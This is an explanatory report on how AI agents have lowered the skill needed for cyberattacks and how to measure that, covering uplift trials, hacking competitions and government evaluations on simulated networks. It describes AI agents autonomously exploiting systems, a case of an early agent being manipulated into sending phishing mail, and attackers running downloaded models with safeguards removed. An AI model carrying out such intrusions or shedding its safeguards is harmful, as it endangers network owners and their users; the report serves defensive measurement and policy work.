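# Falling Technical Barriers to Building Autonomous Cyberattack Agents, and How to Measure the Threshold

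## What the warning says and what would have to be measured

An autonomous cyberattack agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of an attack on computer networks and chooses its own next steps, with little or no human direction. The agents in this report run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Through 2026, security companies and government agencies warned that people need less and less skill, money and time to build such an agent or use someone else's.

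In October, researchers at the security firm Symantec wrote that one captured agent "lowers the skill required to run a broad exploitation campaign", according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). In November, Google's threat analysts gave a "low barrier to entry" as one reason criminals and state hackers would keep using attack software of this kind, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The same week, the FBI described attackers with "minimal technical expertise" who run complex operations against many targets at once, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

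The warning predates most of the tools it concerns. In March 2025 Symantec's staff got Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to write and send a phishing email. They speculated that later agents would "massively reduce the barriers to entry for attackers", according to TechRadar's *AI agents can be hijacked to write and send phishing attacks*. Google's language then grew stronger from one quarterly report to the next. Its analysts saw no "paradigm shift" in February 2026, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described "industrial-scale application" of generative models. By early September the analysts had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in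 cyberattacks* (2026). In November they reported finding exploitation with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The trend is fairly clear, but none of these statements quantifies how much skill or money an attacker needed before and how much is enough now.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first looks for machines that answer over the internet and identifies the software they run. The attacker then checks that software for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that let an outsider break its security. To gain access, the attacker signs in with a stolen password or runs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Once inside the network, the attacker seeks administrator rights, moves from machine to machine, and copies data or locks it for ransom. Professionals divide the sequence into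 smaller steps, and many of them use MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts a year of real attacks by ATT&CK's categories.

Current models do not handle all of these stages equally well. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes a test in which the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity had ten leading models attack a trial system. All ten broke in, which Ensign considered a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. This is one vendor's test on one system, and success at an easy break-in tells us little about harder ones. Still, it is a good reason to ask which stage people mean when they say AI can now hack.

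The age of the flaw matters too. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. An n-day is one that the software's maker has already disclosed or fixed, but it stays open on any machine without the fix. An agent that makes n-days easy to exploit may leave zero-days about as hard as they were. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google's analysts think language models do especially well with n-days because the fix, the release notes and other people's research narrow the search, while finding zero-days takes a much broader analysis. John Hultquist, their chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly still after known, unfixed issues, only faster and on a larger scale.

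### The parts of an agent

The language model is the core of an agent and does its reasoning, but it is only one part. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most security research for still looking at the model alone. An agent also has a harness, the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, look at the result and act again. The tools do the scanning and run the exploits. The agent also needs computing power, which the operator rents by the token (a fragment of a word, the unit in which developers bill for their models), supplies from their own machine, or steals.

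ARTEX, the harness in the FBI's November alert, has no model of its own, so users plug in whichever one they like. Its anonymous author published it in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised security testing. The attackers' copies that the FBI examined mostly used a cheap family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's oversight. A developer can ban abusive customers from a model it hosts, but nobody can stop them from running a downloaded copy. The same applies to harnesses. ARTEX's author took the original down in October, but other people's copies kept circulating.

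Machines could already find and exploit vulnerabilities from end to end in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held its Cyber Grand Challenge. That was years before anyone built an agent on a language model, and specialist teams had built the machines. The new claim in the 2026 warnings is that the operator no longer has to be a specialist.

### Defining the technical barrier

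To say that the barrier has fallen, one has to fix a task T, a success rate p and a date t. Describe an attacker by four quantities: skill (s), money (m), working time (h) and access to models (a). Some combinations are enough for the task at that date and some are not. Write the sufficient ones as a set:

S(T, p, t) = all (s, m, h, a) for which the probability of completing T at date t is at least p.

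The technical barrier is the lower edge of this set, made up of the combinations in which no quantity can be reduced without the success rate dropping below p. It is an edge rather than a single number because attackers can substitute one quantity for another, for instance by paying someone who has the skill they lack. The barrier falls between two dates if the later set contains every combination in the earlier set and some new ones.

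In an invented example, T is breaking into a practice network through one n-day, and p is one half. In January, a trained tester needs two days and $100 of model use. In June, somebody publishes a free harness, and a person who can install software but has never studied security can then succeed half the time with the same two days and $100. The skill component has dropped a long way, while money and time have not changed. Someone tracking only the price of model use would miss this drop.

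Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. ARTEX was free from July, yet in September Google's analysts still called the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers, as Help Net Security reported. Theft can lower the money component without any change in the models. The operators of Symantec's agent ran it on models that other people owned and paid for, and by November stolen access sold on Russian- and Chinese-language markets for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

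The choice of p can reverse a conclusion. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reported that an agent and its operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could confirm three successes, or about 0.65 percent per target. That rate would be a failure for someone who wants to break into one particular bank. But if each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in 460 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)^460, or about 95 percent. An attacker who does not care who the victim is can therefore accept a very low p, as long as each attempt costs almost nothing.

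T has to include the defences and whether the attacker must go unnoticed. The Straits Times reported that Horizon3, another security firm, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5 percent of the time, against 37 percent for human hackers. An agent therefore faces a harder task on a network with good decoys and people who respond to the alarm than on the same network without them. The barrier can rise or fall as defences are improved or neglected, even if AI doesn't change.

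Researchers who want to hold T constant use prepared targets. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security exercise in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. It usually covers one or a few steps of an attack. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents can safely attempt an attack with many steps. Both make p easy to count, but they differ somewhat from real networks.

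Skill is the hardest of the four quantities to specify, and its meaning may be shifting. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill used to separate high-risk actors from low-risk ones, but that orchestration now does. Orchestration here means getting models and tools to work together through a whole operation. The sample includes only people one company caught, so the conclusion may not apply to attackers who go undetected or run their own models. If it does hold, a study that grades participants on their knowledge of exploits is not measuring what now distinguishes high-risk actors.

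### Three claims under one heading

Talk of a falling barrier tends to merge three claims:

- The frontier claim: the best systems can do more than they could.
- The spread claim: weaker attackers can now do what only experts could do before.
- The harm claim: attacks are causing more damage.

Brett Leatherman of the FBI made all three claims in remarks quoted by GovCIO Media. He said that "AI allows midtier actors to have nation-state-type capabilities" and that breaches will grow in scale and impact as AI agents come into use. He may be right about all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

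The most advanced capabilities can improve without becoming available to more people. DARPA's 2016 contest advanced what machines could do but gave amateurs no new capability. The same thing happens when a developer builds a stronger model and keeps it in-house.

Attack capabilities can spread without becoming more advanced. The security firm Sysdig described something close to this in July 2026, when it reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. According to TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Sysdig's Michael Clark wrote that none of the techniques were "novel or sophisticated", but that agents make trying every old vulnerability on every neglected machine "effectively free".

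The spread of these agents also doesn't necessarily cause much harm. In Unit 42's case, the operator's agent could list targets, look up vulnerabilities and start attacks unaided, but the operator obtained only some basic data from the edge of a couple of organisations.

Harm can grow without autonomous agents, because fraudsters can use chatbots and convincing fake videos to take more money without breaking into any system. According to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025 and fraudulent business emails cost them $3 billion, compared with $435 million for the data breach category. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $893 million in losses, of which $632 million came from investment fraud.

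### Four tests for an indicator

Analysts have proposed many indicators of a falling barrier, from benchmark scores to counts of attacks. It helps to sort them by whether they measure the barrier itself, how early they change as it falls, whether others can repeat the measurement, and who does the measuring.

An indicator measures the barrier if it holds the task and the success rate fixed and records what the attacker had to bring. Most of the figures in the news measure activity instead, which may rise because the barrier has fallen or because skilled people have found a tool they like. By early November 2026 researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. The same article describes the figure of about 2,250 customer organisations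 in an attack on a backup service as a count of sign-in attempts, while Infosecurity Magazine had written that the attackers gained access. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but the firm did not say how many attackers were behind them or how many victims they compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which change only afterwards. The FBI's loss totals lag because a victim has to notice the loss, connect it with AI and file a complaint, and the bureau publishes each year's total the following year. It first counted AI-related complaints in its report on 2025, and it thinks the total may be too low. If attacks with agents rose sharply in August 2026, the annual figures would not show it until 2027. An agent's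 success rate on a cyber range and the price of running it can both change long before that. But leading indicators can give false alarms, because a system may succeed on a range and never harm a real network.

Some of the evidence is much easier for outsiders to reproduce than the rest. Anyone with the same model, harness and budget can rerun a published CTF test and see whether the score holds. Outsiders can't do the same with Google's account of intrusions at its clients, because the underlying records are private. Honeypots, or decoy systems, fall somewhere in between. Anyone can set one up, but each draws different visitors and records only what reaches it. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon's honeypots caught ARTEX agents at work in October and November, but that Amazon could not verify what those agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

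Nearly all the field evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Google's announcement of its November findings also promoted its own defence product, as the post in ETV Bharat shows. Developers who test their own models have a different interest, since a bad result can delay a release. Neither interest makes a finding false, and these firms see intrusions and misuse that no university can. But a statement against its author's interest deserves extra weight. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew after the campaign against the 460 targets that "most of the AI attacks we're seeing are not very successful," even though his employer would profit from alarm.

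## Trials with people: does AI let novices attack?

Researchers can test directly whether AI lowers the skill an attack requires by giving AI to some people, withholding it from others and counting how many in each group succeed. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The trial ended in January 2026 and showed no clear effect. In June, RAND published a second study in which a newer AI agent completed the same challenges almost unaided.

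### How to calculate uplift

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes "uplift" as the change in people's performance on a task when they use AI, compared with how they would have performed without it. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers instead assign people at random to a group with AI or a group without it. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so researchers can use the results of the group without AI to estimate how the other group would have performed without it.

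The simplest calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = (success rate with AI) − (success rate without AI).

If 30 of 100 people succeed without AI and 45 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Some researchers use the ratio instead, which here is 1.5. The choice matters when few people succeed, because a rise from 2 to 6 percent triples the success rate but adds only 4 points. Uplift can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer.

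An uplift trial measures how people's success rate changes with their access to models, while the task and working time stay fixed. Uplift is related to the technical barrier but distinct from it. To locate the skill component of the barrier, a trial has to include people of several skill levels and record which of them succeed.

### RAND's randomised trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which began in September 2025. The 157 participants worked on three kinds of task: network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND compared people in different skill tiers, from novices to technical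 participants, and counted how many completed each of three attack chains.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices with AI completed the easiest chain at a rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, and the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the uplift estimates "generally statistically insignificant" across the skill tiers.

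RAND observed an 18-point difference among these particular novices. The difference was statistically insignificant, meaning that a gap of that size could plausibly have arisen by chance in the random assignment even if AI made no difference. The two findings are compatible, though either is easily quoted without the other. RAND's published summary omits the completion rates behind each difference, the size of each tier and the confidence intervals (the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well), so readers cannot tell from the summary alone how close the novices' result came to significance.

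A hypothetical example shows how an 18-point gain can fall short of statistical significance. Suppose 78 of the participants were novices, 39 in each group, and 30 percent of those without AI, about 12 people, finished the chain. An 18-point gain would mean that about 19 finished with AI, only seven more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from roughly −3 to +39 points, so AI might have done nothing for these novices, or it might have more than doubled their success rate.

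The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but the uncertainty in that 13-point gap combines the uncertainty of both estimates. With 39 people in each of the four groups and similar success rates, the interval would extend about 30 points to either side. RAND mentions that other studies have found "skill-levelling" effects, in which AI helps weaker performers more, which makes the pattern more believable, but this trial can't establish it.

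The speed results need similar care. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures also leave out people who didn't finish, which could bias the comparison even in a larger sample. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed. If so, the finishers with AI are not comparable to the finishers without it, even though participants were randomly assigned.

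Two other findings help explain why so few people reached the end. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, which RAND calls "onboarding" uplift. It gave them some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to carry on. Models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. Someone running a downloaded model with its safeguards removed would not lose time to refusals, though the model might be weaker.

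### What a null result excludes

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent risk of declaring an effect that isn't there. With n people in each group, a success rate of p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the smallest difference that meets both standards is approximately

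p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the measured difference typically varies by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 percent power.

With 78 people per group, roughly RAND's numbers, and an assumed success rate of 30 percent without AI, the formula gives a difference of between 21 and 22 points. A trial of this size could therefore reliably detect a change only if AI raised success to nearly 52 percent or more. If AI added 10 points, the trial would miss the effect about three times out of four. Detecting 10 points with 80 percent power would take about 350 people per group, and detecting 5 points would take almost 1,400. Splitting the sample into skill tiers reduces power further, because each comparison then uses only a fraction of the participants.

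Under these assumptions, a null result means that a very large effect across the whole sample, such as a jump from 30 to 70 percent, is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. If the measured difference were 5 points, the interval would run from about −10 to +20. A trial of this size would usually miss a 10-point rise in the share of people who can complete an attack, even though such a rise would matter a great deal to defenders.

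The null result on the harder chains is more informative, because nearly everyone in both groups failed, which leaves little room for a hidden effect. If none of 78 people succeed, the true success rate is very likely below 4 percent (a rule of thumb divides three by the number of people). RAND reported that "nearly all" failed, not all, so the limit would be somewhat higher. Still, this is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not get most non-experts through a difficult attack in the eight hours they had. It is weaker evidence about what a criminal with weeks to spare could do. Even a 2 percent success rate would produce 20 capable attackers from every thousand people who tried.

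### The re-test with agents

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the total cost of model use was less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

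The models were newer than those in the trial and, unlike them, ran in a harness. A person using a chatbot has to describe the target, judge the advice, carry it out and report what happened. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps, and an agent takes over most of them.

A student competition gives some idea of how much that person matters. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour CTF with 17 new challenges. Poor instructions and missing context from the players often limited solving more than the model's reasoning did. Some novices repeated their requests, hoping for a better answer. The researchers also ran four agent designs with three Claude models on the same challenges. The best combination scored enough points for second place overall and cost $96.32. With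 weaker models, the designs all did similarly badly, which suggests that a good harness cannot make up for a poor model. RAND changed the model and the harness together, so its re-test can't show how much each contributed.

RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves rather than running a second randomised trial. They assigned nobody to a group and measured no novices, so uplift cannot be calculated. Subtracting the near-zero completion rates of 2025 from the agent's perfect score would compare recruited participants with researchers who knew how to set up the software. In one case, a model also saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made on the target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly repaired. Some of the times and costs may also be lower than they would be on a fresh target.

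The re-test puts an upper limit on what the challenges require. Someone who can install Claude Code, spend under $20 and give plain instructions can solve them at least some of the time. In the trial, eight hours with a chatbot had usually not been enough, even for technical participants. This is strong evidence that the skill needed for these tasks fell between August 2025 and April 2026. RAND also infers that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. That is plausible but less certain, because the challenges had no defenders and, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, AI may be helping defenders too.

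A proper trial of agents can be small. If 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 90 percent succeed with an agent, ten people in each group would almost certainly be enough to show the difference. It is harder to recruit real novices and have them install the agent, instruct it and get it unstuck without help. There is little evidence so far from studies of this kind. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes how an undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent framework to explore tasks from a national competition. The description is useful, but it covers only one person.

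### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, has data from a much larger sample. In November 2025 it ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF with 36 challenges. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

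Press accounts disagree about who benefited most. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) has the opposite emphasis. The original report resolves most of this, because it contains two different measurements:

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
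|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Among higher-ranked teams, the AI teams have a smaller advantage in challenges solved but a larger one in speed. Each article leads with one of these results. SecurityBrief also wrote that the "output" of elite teams rose as much as 4.1 times, but that is the 312 percent speed gain expressed as a multiple. Elite AI teams' solve rate was 1.69 times the human rate. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

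The speed results are less clear for lower-performing teams. Hack The Box's report compares medians across all teams that solved challenges and finds AI teams 43 percent faster, whereas Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box adds in *Stop hiring like it's 2025* that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

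None of this measures uplift for novices. The tiers come from the teams' ranking in the competition itself, so a low-ranked AI team may consist of experienced engineers whose agent failed. Teams also chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed before the competition started, even though Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison".

There is good reason to think that skilled teams were more likely to use AI agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entrant in the AI competition who used an agent they already maintained, ran it on several machines at once, and switched between models and harnesses when it got stuck. The agent finished fifth. The top three AI teams stood to win $50,000 in AI credits, which would attract people who build such systems. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that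 17 of the top 25 teams in a later Hack The Box contest used agents, though the company did not claim that the agents were the reason those teams ranked so high. If strong teams are more likely to adopt agents, a simple comparison of teams with and without them credits AI with some of the teams' own skill.

The human teams probably included many casual entrants as well, since more than half of those that attempted a challenge solved none. Among teams that solved at least one, the solve rates were 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without, a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 3.2. Hack The Box also calculated the 3.2 figure by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives a challenge that few humans solved as much weight as one that many solved. On the "easy" challenges, for example, the solve rate was 20.1 percent for AI teams and 5.9 percent for human teams, a larger ratio than on the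 "very easy" ones (42.6 and 19.1 percent) but a smaller gap in percentage points.

### How quickly the results age

A randomised trial comes closer than any other kind of evidence to measuring the barrier, because it fixes the task and records participants' skills. Researchers must choose which skills to record, and a trial that sorts people only by security knowledge could class its most capable attackers as novices. In the student competition, Tang and colleagues found that people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This fits Anthropic's finding that orchestration now distinguishes dangerous users from others.

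RAND's trial also does well on independence, because a government body commissioned it and neither organisation sells the models or protection against them. Hack The Box, by contrast, sells training and recommends that companies respond to NeuroGrid by investing in it. Repeating a trial is possible but expensive, and the original models may no longer be available. A developer may also update a model halfway through a study, so Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 specialists about their uplift studies, list fixed model versions among the remedies. People in the control group may use AI anyway. The studies the specialists discussed had a median of 110 participants, so weak statistical power is a common problem.

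Human trials do worst on timing. In principle, uplift is a leading indicator, because a trial can show that people are able to attack before anyone does. But RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and the re-test on 25 June. The re-test describes capabilities as of April, so agents had overtaken the trial's headline result before it was published.

In a parallel case from biology, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined conversations from a 2025 trial in which novices used chatbots for laboratory work. One explanation for the disappointing results had been that novices lacked practical know-how that text can't supply. They found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice, and that newer models were more accurate. A null result caused by a lack of hands-on skill should last longer than one caused by bad advice, which can stop holding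 with the next model. Anyone who relies on an old null result therefore needs to know which of these explains it.

Novices' abilities without AI change less from year to year than models' abilities do, so a trial's control-group results stay useful for a while after its AI results are out of date. RAND reused its old challenges in this way, though only with its own staff as operators. AISI has since tested much stronger systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through a well-defended simulated company network on their own, and that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

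## Tests of agents working alone

Tests without human participants take much less time than trials like RAND's. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. An agent can attempt the same task as often as the budget allows, and testers can give the same tasks to each new model. This makes such tests the best evidence on the frontier claim, that the strongest systems can do more than before.

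### Time horizons

To track models over several years, testers need a measure of task difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. One candidate is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the person's working time rather than the model's.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks. Each tests a skill such as attacking a website or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran the models on all of them.

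The usual way to turn such results into a time horizon is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t. The number h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Analysts choose the h and β that make the model's actual record of successes and failures most probable. The horizon at any other success rate p then follows from rearranging the formula:

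t_p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

Two invented agents, both with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, show why the choice of p matters:

| Expert's time for the task | Agent A (β = 1) | Agent B (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 79% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

Agent A has an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Agent B's is under 4 minutes, even though B does better on the longest tasks and would suit an attacker who can tolerate many failures.

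AISI reports an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, which cover only some of the skills an attack requires. Models also fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed easily at others that people find hard, so the time a person needs is a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

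### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to calculate how long the horizon takes to double. It estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Over two years, those rates would multiply it by about 8 and 34.

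The change between the November and February figures may overstate how much progress sped up, because both are slopes fitted to a handful of past models, and a few new releases can shift a slope a good deal. When AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 7.6. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data by METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks. This agreement supports AISI's estimate because METR uses different tasks and a slightly different selection of models.

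Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. At the February rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months. But by May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks in the suite estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish that its horizon is eight hours. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

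No later estimate of the doubling time seems to have replaced these. In early December, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee about the pace of AI, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still gave doubling times of eight months and under five months, adding only that the strongest models since February were improving faster.

### When models outgrow the test

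The number is probably missing because of saturation, which happens when models do so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures to show where success begins to drop. If a model completes every task up to 12 hours, the longest in AISI's suite, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

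Until April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's collection of CTFs. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than four points between the two evaluations, so GPT-5.5's lead of under three points does not show that it is the better attacker.

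A high score can also come from memory. If a test's solutions were online when a developer collected training data, the model may have been trained on them, which is called contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities made public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, that were not part of the test. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a strong model, but memory is a poor explanation for finding two unknown flaws in such heavily studied software.

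Some tests still include challenges that the tested models can't solve. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither it nor the model Irregular compared it with solved any rated "Elite". A result like this is more useful than another perfect score because it shows roughly where the ability ends.

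### What ten attempts can show

Single tasks don't show whether an agent can sustain a long attack, so AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines in four connected parts. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its training) had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed that range.

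For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch gives 2 completed attempts out of 10 and AISI's post in May gives 3. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. If a model completes a fraction q of n attempts, a standard 95 percent interval for its true success rate, known as the Wilson interval, runs between

[q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

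For 3 of 10 this gives about 11 to 60 percent, and for 6 of 10 about 31 to 83 percent. The two intervals mostly overlap. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, shows that a gap of at least three completions would occur more than a third of the time if both checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good. The completion counts on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, but its success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more plausible.

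Tests of autonomous agents usually have small samples. In one exercise, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, an average of fewer than nine per model on each range. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes almost a hundred runs.

Counting completed steps makes each attempt more informative, because it distinguishes a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all the steps, with Sol slightly ahead. Within months, the range had little room left to show further improvement on this measure.

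### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The designers deliberately left a weak route for models to find in AISI's earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

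AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what happened the first time AISI used the range:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

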